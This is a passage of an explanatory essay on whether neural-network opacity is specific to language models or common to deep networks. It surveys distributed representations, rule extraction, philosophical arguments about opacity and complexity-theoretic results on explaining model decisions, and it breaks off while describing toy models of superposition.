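# Is opacity specific to large language models, or common to all deep neural networks?

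## What the question asks, and what a distributed representation is

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on text and produces text. Some laws treat these models as a class of their own, and critics and researchers often call them black boxes. Networks that sort photographs, play chess or process protein sequences draw the same complaint. Opacity here means that an expert with full access to a model cannot say why it gives the outputs it gives. It may come from something peculiar to language models, from a design that all deep neural networks share, or from something else, such as size.

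### Neurons, layers and depth

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps. One neuron (many papers write "unit") computes a single number: it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. For a whole layer of neurons side by side, the calculation fits on one line:

h = f(Wx + b)

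Here x is the list of inputs, W a table of weights with one row for each neuron, b the list of biases, f the curve and h the list of results. A common choice for f in the 1980s and 1990s was the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any total z into the range from 0 to 1. A deep network repeats the step, so that h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on to the output. Depth is the number of layers a signal passes through. Without the curve, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer could, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ multiplies out to one table of weights and one list of biases.

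Training sets the weights, usually by back-propagation, which measures the error at the output, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The people who set the task decide what the inputs and outputs stand for. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) defines hidden neurons as those whose states the task does not specify. Nobody decides in advance what a hidden neuron should stand for, so anyone who wants to know has to find out after training.

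Sometimes that is easy. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden neurons to detect whether a row of six on/off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. In the trained network, each hidden neuron's weights on mirror-image positions are equal and opposite, so a symmetrical row adds up to zero. Both hidden neurons then stay off, and the output neuron turns on because it has a positive bias. On each side of the middle, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible half-rows gives a different sum, which only its mirror image cancels. The two hidden neurons have the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical row switches one of them on, and that neuron suppresses the output. This explanation of the network is complete, and it is faithful in the strict sense that it matches the computation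 the model performs.

### Secret, unreadable, unexplained

People who say that nobody understands a neural network may mean different things. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate corporate or state secrecy, as when a company withholds its weights and outsiders see only the inputs and outputs. The second is technical illiteracy. The third arises from the characteristics and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Disclosure would fix the first and education the second, but the weights could still be unreadable.

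Most researchers have that unreadability in mind. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) use "black box" for any model whose operations a practitioner cannot easily interpret by inspecting it, not just for a model that outsiders reach through a company's interface. They count all but the very simplest neural networks as black boxes. This ignorance is odd because, as the abstract of AI3SD's talk *Neural Networks and Explanatory Opacity* points out, explanations in neuroscience often consist of the mechanism behind a phenomenon, and a network's designers already have the entire mechanism, along with the training data and the training algorithm.

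The remaining complaint is that we can't explain why training ended with these weights and not others. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but no such guarantee exists for deep networks. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) distinguishes training-opacity from inference-opacity, which concerns how a finished network gets from input to output. The symmetry network has training-opacity without inference-opacity, because anyone can follow what its weights do, but this doesn't explain why a particular random start led to them.

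Opacity here means that people can see a model's weights but cannot interpret them. Secrecy is a separate issue, because an owner can keep any type of model secret, even a simple points score. The outcome of training matters only to the extent that it makes the finished weights easier or harder to interpret.

Two tests from Lipton help define "readable". A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A model can pass one test and fail the other. A points score with fifty thousand clear entries is decomposable but too long for anyone to work through. A person with a calculator can work through a network of a dozen neurons in a few minutes and still may have no idea what any of the intermediate numbers mean.

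### Local and distributed codes

An intermediate number in a network may mean nothing by itself, mainly because of how networks store concepts. In a local code, each neuron stands for one thing, so ten neurons that are each either on or off can name ten things, and anyone with the list of names can read the network's state directly. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern over all ten neurons, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the definition that researchers still use, in which many neurons represent each entity and each neuron helps represent many entities. If all 1,024 patterns are in use, any given neuron is on in 512 of them, so knowing that it is on still leaves 512 possibilities.

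Hinton and colleagues valued such codes for their efficiency. If n neurons record the position of a point in k-dimensional space, and each responds whenever the point falls inside its own zone of radius r, the accuracy of the whole set is proportional to n·r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore multiplies the accuracy by 32. Larger zones make each neuron less specific but the whole set more accurate, which improves the network's performance but makes the network harder to understand by inspecting one neuron at a time.

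Distributed representations also help a network generalize. If the patterns for "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" overlap, changing the weights to record that a chimpanzee likes onions automatically changes what the network predicts about gorillas. A local code would need extra machinery to do that. But because every connection helps to store many patterns, no one can point to the place that holds a particular fact. The scheme also works well only if few of the possible features occur at the same time, because when too many are present, their patterns blend together. The same condition appears in the theory of superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons.

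Local codes, which assign one concept to each neuron, don't guarantee understanding either. Hinton and colleagues warned that people who wire such a network by hand easily come to believe they understand it. That belief is often an illusion if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

### Hinton's family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) is the classic demonstration that training can produce a distributed code by itself. It describes a small network built to complete statements about relatives. The statements were about two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. Twelve relation words (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) yield 104 facts about the two families. Given a person and a relation, such as Colin and "has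 aunt", the network had to switch on the output neurons for the right people, in this case both of Colin's aunts.

The input code was strictly local, with 24 neurons for the people and 12 for the relations, and one neuron on in each group. Hinton chose it so that the input would not hint at who resembles whom. The 24 people neurons fed six hidden neurons, and the 12 relation neurons fed another six. Both groups of six fed a central layer of 12, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output neurons, one for each person. That makes three hidden layers, and the layer sizes imply 576 connections. Six neurons had to carry the identity of 24 people, so they could not use one neuron per person.

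Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and held back four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. The network got all four unseen facts right in one run and three in the other. The test is tiny, but the network could not have succeeded by learning to associate particular people with particular answers, because those pairs never occurred in training.

To see what the six people neurons had come to encode, Hinton drew their incoming weights. He drew each neuron as two rows of rectangles, white for positive weights and black for negative ones, with the area showing the size of the weight. The English people were in the top row and their Italian counterparts were directly underneath, so the rows differ only if the neuron distinguishes nationality. Neuron 1 mostly distinguished English from Italian. Neuron 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate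 value for the middle generation, and neuron 6 encoded the branch of the family, although the words "generation" and "branch" don't appear in the training data.

None of the six neurons for the first person encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He reasoned that the relation word already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One of the six relation neurons encoded only the sex of the answer. He expected that there would have been more pressure to encode the first person's sex if the list of relations had included "spouse". On this account, the task determines which concepts the network represents, so an analyst who looks for an obvious human category may not find it.

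This network's code for people is distributed by any definition, since Colin is represented by a pattern over six neurons, each of which is part of the patterns for many people. Several of the neurons are still easy to read because they line up with properties that have ordinary names, though neurons in a distributed code need not do so. The network's code for nationality, for example, is close to local.

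Two further circumstances made the network easier to interpret. First, each weight into the six neurons that represent people comes from a named person, so the analyst gets a labelled list. The central layer receives input only from other hidden neurons, so its incoming weights have no such labels. Hinton did not interpret the twelve neurons in that layer, and he named the roles of only three of the six that represent people. Second, he adjusted the training specifically to make the weights easier to interpret. After every update he shrank all the weights by 0.2 per cent, so that only useful ones stayed large. Without that shrinkage, training still brought the error close to zero in 573 passes.

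### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Within a few years people were using such networks for diagnosis and prediction, and complaining that they could not interpret them. Baron, in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, a survey of March 1994, used the phrase "black boxes" for systems whose decisions no one can explain. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential unless they could provide some explanation. Both surveys covered rule extraction as a remedy, which turns a trained network into a list of if-then rules. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988 and found 89 papers that met their criteria, with a burst in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival. Most of the methods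 suit networks with few layers.

Andrews and colleagues classify rule-extraction methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods write a rule for each hidden neuron and then chain the rules together. Pedagogical methods describe only how the network's outputs depend on its inputs. Eclectic methods mix the two.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree, a flow chart of simple tests, to imitate a network. TREPAN replaces the correct labels on the training examples with the network's outputs, then grows the tree one test at a time, each time where a new test is expected to remove the most disagreement with the network. When a branch has too few real examples, TREPAN generates more that fit the branch and runs the network on them, so that every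 test is based on at least 1,000 cases. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 tests to keep the trees readable. On unseen cases, the trees agreed with their networks 95.9 per cent of the time for votes in Congress, 94.1 per cent for heart disease, 92.4 per cent for protein-coding DNA and 85.7 per cent for promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts.

These networks had at most one hidden layer, of no more than 40 neurons, yet Craven and Shavlik called what such networks learn "usually incomprehensible to humans". Their trees did not make the networks comprehensible. A tree that disagrees with its network on one promoter in seven is a separate model that behaves similarly, and even full agreement would leave the hidden neurons unexplained. TREPAN does not examine those neurons, which is why, as Craven and Shavlik remark, it would work equally well on learning systems without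 neurons, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun sought rules that provably match the network. He argued that translating a network neuron by neuron fails when its representation is distributed, because single hidden neurons then do not stand for clear logical entities. He tested his method on a network with five hidden neurons that modelled a robot arm, where the rules had to specify which joint positions keep the arm clear of the table. About eleven rules covered half of all positions, but ten thousand covered only 84.4 per cent. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and no finite set of box-shaped rules can fill a curved region exactly. The form of the rules is surely part of the problem, since engineers can describe the arm's motion with a few trigonometric equations. Whether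 a network counts as opaque therefore depends partly on the language used to explain it.

### The rival answers

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, listed several causes of opacity. Typical networks of the time had hundreds or thousands of parameters. The effect of one input often depended on the values of others, so it could not be stated on its own. The hidden neurons also often learned distributed representations. Craven did not try to separate these causes, and the present dispute is largely about how to do so.

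If opacity depends on the type of model, methods that work on other networks should work less well on language models. Evidence for this would be an image or chess network that researchers can understand, and a language model of similar size and depth that they can't understand with the same tools and effort. Finding the same tangled structure in both would be evidence against it. The record of the 1990s also counts against the strong claim that opacity arrived with language models.

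If opacity follows from depth and distributed representation, it should appear wherever those two occur, whatever the data. It should also shrink when a researcher removes one of them and keeps everything else the same, for instance by forcing each neuron to stand for a single concept. A deep network with a distributed representation would show that the two are not enough to cause opacity if people could interpret every layer. Hinton's network is close to such a counterexample, but its middle layer was not interpreted.

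The third possibility is that size, training, data or task causes the opacity, in which case the most informative comparisons are between networks of the same design. If people could read a small copy of a network but not a large one, that would point to size. Lipton's remark that a sufficiently large linear model, rule list or decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network also points indirectly to size, since none of those models has a hidden layer. If two networks of equal size did the same job but only one was legible, that would point to training. If legibility changed with new data or a new task, as Hinton expected from adding "spouse", that would point to the data or task.

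More than one of these answers may be true, because depth could be necessary for a certain kind of opacity and size could determine how severe it is. Success in interpreting a network is also stronger evidence than failure, since success proves that the network's design allows interpretation, while failure may only mean that a better method is needed.

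## Attempts to isolate the cause by argument and by proof

Trained networks usually have all the suspected causes of opacity at once, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Philosophers have tried to separate the causes with thought experiments, and computer scientists by proving how much computation it takes to explain the decisions of different kinds of model.

### Adding one property to a transparent model

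In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard takes a model that people agree is transparent, adds one property in the most natural way, and asks whether the result is opaque. If it is, that property is sufficient for opacity. He doesn't start with an opaque network and remove a suspected cause, because that test can mislead when the network is opaque for more than one reason. Similarly, if a book is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

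He starts with small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers. One of his trees tests color and shape, and outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. A naive Bayes classifier treats each input as separate evidence. To classify a film review, it combines the probability of each word in positive reviews, does the same for negative reviews, and picks the more likely class. Anyone can calculate those probabilities by counting words in the training data.

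Søgaard applies the test to five properties that nearly all deep networks share, and reaches separate conclusions about inference-opacity, which concerns how a trained model gets from input to output, and training-opacity, which concerns how the data led to the model's parameters.

Size is sufficient for inference-opacity. With a small naive Bayes classifier, someone can explain how a 100-word review was classified by saying that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones. As reviews get longer, the lists of positive and negative words grow until nobody can hold them in mind, and often no shorter list would explain the result. Søgaard thinks a decision tree with thousands or millions of nested conditions is inference-opaque too. Size isn't sufficient for training-opacity, because each probability in even a huge naive Bayes classifier still comes from simple counting.

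Continuity, the use of continuous values instead of discrete symbols, explains neither kind of opacity. Naive Bayes classifiers already work with continuous numbers, and a decision tree that splits on whether someone is older than 15 is no harder to read than one that splits on color.

Nonlinearity fails too. The tree for cylinders and boxes is already nonlinear, since no weighted sum of "red" and "cylinder" separates its two classes. The usual source of nonlinearity in a modern network is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Søgaard compares such functions to simple tax systems, where a new rate applies above a threshold. To show that people can also follow a sequence of them, he gives this example:

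f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, otherwise x

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, otherwise x

If x is at most 15, neither condition holds and the output is x. If x is above 15 but at most 30, the first step doesn't change it and the second gives 4x + 3. If x is above 30, the first step gives 3x + 4, which is more than 94, so the second step also applies and gives 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19. No ReLU network could compute this function exactly, because its output jumps from 123 to 379 as x passes 30, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. The example still shows that a short sequence of thresholds is about as easy to trace as a small decision tree.

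Instrumentality means that the network relies on parameters and hidden neurons to which nobody has assigned a meaning. Søgaard replies that scientists combine variables all the time. Mass, for example, is volume times density, yet a decision tree that used mass would not be opaque. He accepts that a combination of very many inputs can be hard to understand, but attributes the difficulty to size.

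Incrementality means that training adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples, so the result may depend on the order of the batches. This is sufficient for training-opacity, even in a network with two parameters, unless the method guarantees the same result for every order, as ID5R, an incremental algorithm for growing decision trees, does. Incrementality does not affect inference-opacity, because a network's random starting weights could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, be identical to the weights that another network reached by training, and the two networks would then be equally easy or hard to read.

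Søgaard concludes that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them. He also proposes what he calls a bold hypothesis, "No small models are inference-opaque", having found no counterexample in the literature. He doesn't claim to have proved that size is the only cause. He classifies models by his own judgement of what an expert would find transparent, not by trials with readers, and he gives no figure for the size at which a model becomes opaque.

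### Objections from Boge, Zerilli and Lipton

The philosopher Boge, whom Søgaard criticizes, thinks that deep learning brings its own kind of opacity. Boge separates how-opacity, which concerns how training changes the function a network computes, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned. In an ordinary scientific model, such as the equation for a damped oscillation, each symbol stands for something, for example the frequency or the friction. In a deep network, only the inputs and outputs have an interpretation, and the weights between them are just numbers adjusted by training. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) raises the similar worry that some weights may have no meaning and that neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

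Boge illustrates the point with a network that has two hidden neurons and computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Søgaard's tree for cylinders and boxes has the same logic, apart from which answer counts as 1. One set of weights that works is h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. It is possible to see what these hidden neurons do without assigning them meanings in advance. h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, h₂ is 1 only when both are, and subtracting 2h₂ makes the output 0 in that case.

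Boge accepts that researchers can link neurons in image networks to edges or hues, but regards any resulting model as the researchers' own construction, not something inside the network. That makes little difference to opacity in the sense used here, because if the researchers' account matches the computation, an expert can say why the network gives its outputs. The lack of assigned meanings explains why researchers have to do this work, but doesn't show that it must fail. Søgaard adds that people also attribute inference-opacity to models other than deep networks, so if what-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ slightly from inference-opacity.

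*Explaining machine learning decisions* (Zerilli, 2020) gives more weight to linearity. A model is fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, so it must be both linear and small. A large linear model is not fathomable, but it is still intelligible, because a person can inspect it piece by piece. Deep networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible. Søgaard objects that a one-line rule such as "report 'confident' if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2" is nonlinear but easy to understand. He adds that a deep network can generally be translated into a decision tree. He argues that if networks are always unintelligible, trees must be too, and only size can explain why small trees seem clear.

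The rule about confidence is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligible models must be linear. The argument from translation is weaker, because a translation can preserve every decision and still change how easy the model is to read. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies the reverse translation, from trees into networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can reproduce a tree's decisions exactly if we check only whether its score passes a threshold. But a network whose score matched the tree's abrupt yes-or-no output would be infinitely complex on a standard measure of geometric complexity. Models that make the same decisions can therefore differ greatly in their internal form.

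Lipton agrees with Søgaard that large linear models can lose their transparency, but doesn't think size is the only cause. Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as deep networks that work on raw data, and nobody can say what a weight on such an input refers to. Weights can be hard to interpret even when the inputs are clear. For example, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

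Lipton also notes that the size of a tree may grow much faster than the work it takes to reach one decision. This is a problem for Søgaard's claim about size. A balanced binary tree with about a million (2²⁰) leaves reaches each decision after twenty questions, which anyone can read. An ordinary multilayer network with a million weights may use nearly all of them for every input. Both models are too big to take in as a whole, but only the tree's individual decisions can be explained briefly. The difference is how much of the model each decision uses, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

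### Depth and distributed representation in Søgaard's scheme

Søgaard's list includes neither depth nor distributed representation. He treats depth as a kind of size, arguing that a sequence of simple steps becomes hard to follow only when it is long. But networks of the same size can differ in depth. For example, if a network has one input and a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons, the graph of its output has at most 21 straight pieces, because each neuron can add one bend. If the 20 neurons are instead arranged in ten layers of two, the network still has 61 weights and biases but can produce 1,024 pieces. It does so if each layer computes 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so that each further layer doubles the number of pieces.

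Depth can therefore make a function far more complicated without adding parameters. This network is still easy to explain because every layer folds the line in half. If training had set the weights, the ten layers would probably all differ, and there might be no such simple explanation. The example shows that depth is different from size, but it doesn't show that depth is enough to make a network opaque.

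Distributed representation comes closest to what Søgaard calls instrumentality, but his example of mass covers only half of it. Mass combines several inputs into one named quantity. A distributed code also spreads each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron may not represent anything we have a name for. His test can cover this case too. A points score might have 500 named entries, each with its own weight. If we replace the entries with 500 mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the entries, and adjust the final weights so that every applicant still gets the same total, nobody can interpret any final weight by itself.

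The opacity here seems to come from size and the type of code together. Mixing makes the individual numbers meaningless, and size makes it hard to recover the meaning. Søgaard could attribute the opacity to size alone, since the table of mixtures contains 250,000 numbers, but a table with the same dimensions that simply copied each entry would leave the score as readable as before. Size still matters, because if only two entries, a and b, were mixed into a + b and a − b, a reader could undo the mixture in their head. Whether a small network can be opaque is then an empirical question, and networks with a handful of polysemantic neurons are an obvious way to test it.

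### Explanation as a computing problem

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use theorems instead of judgements about what looks transparent. They define several questions about a model's decision and compare how hard it is for a computer to answer them for different classes of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. If a question is provably easier to answer for one class than for another, they call the first class "more c-interpretable" with respect to that question, where c stands for complexity.

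A small loan example shows what the questions are. Suppose a lender approves an application if

2·job + 2·savings + home − 2·missed payment ≥ 3,

where each item is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An applicant with a job and a home, no savings and a missed payment gets 2 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the lender refuses.

The *minimum change required* is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision. Here it is one, because either savings or a clean payment record would raise the score to 3.

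A *minimum sufficient reason* is the smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are. The lack of savings is not enough by itself, since someone with a job, a home and a clean record still scores 3. The missed payment is not enough either, since someone with a job, a home and savings still scores 3. Together they limit the score to 1, so the minimum sufficient reason has two facts.

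*Counting completions* means fixing some inputs and counting how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval. If the lender knows only that the applicant owns a home, 4 of the 8 possible combinations lead to approval. If the lender knows only that the applicant has no savings, 1 of the 8 does.

Barceló and colleagues compare three classes of model. Free binary decision diagrams generalize decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin. Perceptrons are networks without a hidden layer, like the loan formula. Multilayer perceptrons have hidden layers of ReLU neurons. The results below include those for checking whether a given set of facts is a sufficient reason.

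| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, and coNP contains those for which it can check a proposed counterexample that quickly. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems NP methods could solve given instant answers to any NP problem, and #P contains the problems of counting solutions. Complete problems are the hardest in their class. Most experts believe no fast general method exists for any of the entries other than P.

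A minimum change is easy to find for a perceptron because each input has a fixed effect. A computer can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision, then flip them in that order until the decision changes. The same ranking gives a minimum sufficient reason, and the method stays fast with a million inputs. For a decision diagram, the computer works back from the leaves to the first question, recording at each point the fewest changes that would lead to the opposite answer. Neither method works for a multilayer network, because the effect of one input may depend on all the others.

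The ranking of the simple models depends on the question. Counting is easier for decision diagrams than for perceptrons, but finding minimum sufficient reasons is harder. Counting for perceptrons is also less difficult than the table suggests, because fast methods can closely approximate the count. Barceló and colleagues show that no such methods exist for multilayer networks under standard assumptions.

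Barceló and colleagues prove that minimum change is hard for multilayer networks by using a known hard problem called vertex cover. The problem is to decide whether k guards, placed at junctions on a street map, can watch every street, if each guard can watch all the streets that meet at their junction. The proof uses a network with one input for each junction, where switching on an input stands for placing a guard there. The network outputs yes if every street has a guard at either end, and no otherwise. With no guards, it outputs no. The smallest number of inputs that must change to get a yes is then the smallest number of guards needed, so a fast general method for minimum change would also solve vertex cover quickly.

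### How much depth the proofs need

Barceló and colleagues remark that all their hardness results for networks hold with "a small, fixed number of layers", without giving the number. Building the street-map network gate by gate, as their proof describes, produces four hidden layers, but one is enough. Each street between junctions u and v gets a hidden neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v), which is 1 if neither end has a guard and 0 otherwise. The network outputs yes only if these neurons' outputs add up to zero. For minimum change, the jump in difficulty therefore comes with the first hidden layer, and further layers leave the problem in the same complexity class.

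To separate shallow from deep networks, Barceló and colleagues use parameterized complexity, the study of whether a problem stays manageable when one number in it is small. Here that number is k, the number of changes. Vertex cover stays manageable because a known method solves it in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the map. Other NP-complete problems appear not to stay manageable, and researchers sort those into hierarchies of increasing difficulty. The levels of the hierarchy used here, W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, correspond to logical circuits of increasing depth whose gates output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

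The theorem covers networks in which the number of digits in each weight and bias is at most logarithmic in the number of neurons. For every t ≥ 1, the minimum-change problem for such networks with 3t + 3 layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. If every level of the W(Maj) hierarchy is strictly harder than the one before, then for every t ≥ 1, networks with 3t + 3 layers are strictly more c-interpretable with respect to minimum change than networks with 9t + 27 layers. This assumption about the hierarchy is of a standard kind but unproved.

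The smallest case, t = 1, compares 6 layers with 36. Barceló and colleagues count the output layer, so these networks have 5 and 35 hidden layers. The 6-layer problem belongs to W(Maj)[10], and the 36-layer problem is W(Maj)[11]-hard. This is evidence that depth alone can make explanation harder. However, the theorem does not show whether 12-layer networks are harder to explain than 6-layer ones, and it covers only one question about the hardest networks of each depth.

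### Explaining one decision and explaining the whole model

These questions are all about one applicant at a time. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask them about a model as a whole. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values settle the decision for every possible applicant. In the loan example it contains all four inputs, since each can change the decision for some applicant. Finding the smallest sufficient reason has the following complexity.

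| Model | For one decision | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For decision diagrams and multilayer networks, the global question is, surprisingly, easier than the local one. Bassan and colleagues explain this by proving that a model has only one global sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed, while a single decision may have an enormous number of local ones. Take a rule that approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions. An applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 such local reasons, one for each way to choose 10 conditions. A person would explain the decision by stating the rule, so in this case the difficulty comes from the form of the explanation and not from the model.

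In perceptrons, by contrast, the weights make single decisions easy to explain, but finding out whether an input ever matters may require a computer to search through combinations of all the others. As a result, hidden layers make it harder to find or check a sufficient reason for one decision, but they don't move the corresponding global questions into a harder class. This is evidence, though perhaps weak, that hidden layers don't cause every kind of difficulty. For an image classifier, the global sufficient reason would include every pixel that could ever change a decision, which may be nearly all of them, so it would explain very little.

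### Hard models without hidden layers

Models without hidden layers can be difficult too, so hidden layers can't be the only source of the difficulty. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, as random forests do with decision trees. Søgaard mentions that people often call random forests inherently transparent, whereas Bassan and colleagues say that people often treat tree ensembles as black boxes. The complexity results better support the black-box view, because ensembles of trees belong to the same classes as multilayer networks for all four questions in the first table.

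This remains true even if every tree is tiny. The number of trees matters more. To explain a decision, a computer can go through every way of choosing one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which is manageable. A hundred trees with 8 leaves each give 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. With a fixed number of trees, some problems, such as finding the minimum change, can be solved in polynomial time, but finding the minimum sufficient reason stays NP-hard even for a single tree.

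Linear models lose their advantage when far fewer are combined. Two are enough to make minimum change NP-complete, and five are enough to make the minimum sufficient reason Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Suppose one model tests whether the sum of some chosen numbers is at least 1,000, and the other tests whether it is at most 1,000. Both output yes only if the sum is exactly 1,000, and deciding whether any choice of numbers reaches an exact total is NP-complete. Two linear models and a vote amount to a network with a single hidden layer of two neurons, so opacity in this formal sense requires neither depth nor many neurons. The proof needs numbers with many digits, because if the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can easily list the possible totals.

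Research on additive models points to interactions between inputs as a cause. A neural additive model has a separate network for each input and adds up their outputs, so no input changes the effect of another. In such a model, the number of checks needed to find a minimum sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Each check is an NP-type problem about one network's possible outputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that if some of the networks receive groups of inputs, even with a low fixed limit on group size, finding a minimum sufficient reason becomes as hard as for neural networks in general and may take exponentially many checks. The proof resembles Søgaard's test, since it adds interactions to an easier class of models and shows that the problem becomes hard. Interactions were also on Craven's list in 1996, but are not among Søgaard's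 five properties.

Additive models can also be hard to explain in some respects. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) starts its hardness proof from a network with a single input, where it is already hard to determine whether the output ever reaches zero or more. With only one input there are no interactions, so the difficulty must come from depth. If the number of layers is fixed, the graph of a one-input ReLU network has few enough straight pieces for a computer to check them all. Without that limit the number of pieces can grow very quickly, as the ten-layer folding network shows. Interactions and depth can therefore each make explanation hard in the formal sense, and ensembles of trees show that interactions can do so outside neural networks too.

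### Computational hardness and human difficulty

The thought experiments and the theorems lead to different conclusions about large linear models. Søgaard considers a linear model with a million inputs opaque, because nobody can keep track of so many contributions. Barceló and colleagues count the same model as easy to explain, because a computer can sort the contributions quickly. Both are right about what they measure. Complexity theory describes how fast the computation grows as models get bigger, and a person has trouble long before a computer does. A minimum sufficient reason containing 40,000 facts, for example, would not help a person understand the model.

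A hard class can also contain models that are easy to understand. The symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues is a multilayer network that can be explained in a few sentences. Worst-case hardness means that no fast method works for every network in the class, and the networks in the proofs are artificial ones that encode street maps or sums. Trained networks may be much easier to explain, or they may be hard for reasons unrelated to these proofs. Barceló and colleagues say that they don't offer a definitive notion of interpretability, and that their rankings depend on the questions they chose.

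Many researchers now study probabilistic reasons, which only have to make a decision likely, not guarantee it. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding these is also hard, both for neural networks and for ensembles of trees.

These explanations have a more serious limitation for the question of distributed representation, because they cover only inputs and outputs, not what each hidden neuron represents. Suppose someone rewrote a network so that each hidden neuron represented one recognizable thing, without changing any outputs. An expert would find the new network much easier to understand, but every minimum change, sufficient reason and count would be the same.

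## A network with one small hidden layer that stores more features than it has neurons

A tiny network with polysemantic neurons is a fair test of Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained many such networks to find out why some neurons in larger models respond to one clear property of the input while others respond to a mix of unrelated properties. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents each feature as its own direction in the space of neuron values. The directions overlap slightly, so the network can represent more features than it has neurons.

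### The toy model

The network has to copy a list of n numbers through a layer of only m hidden neurons, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Together these give x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each number in x is one feature. In an image network a feature might be a curve or a floppy ear, but here the features are random numbers, so the researchers know exactly what the network has to store. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, meaning the values the hidden neurons take when only that feature is present, at full strength. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives how far h points in each feature's direction, and the bias and the ReLU then set small or negative results to zero.

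Each feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

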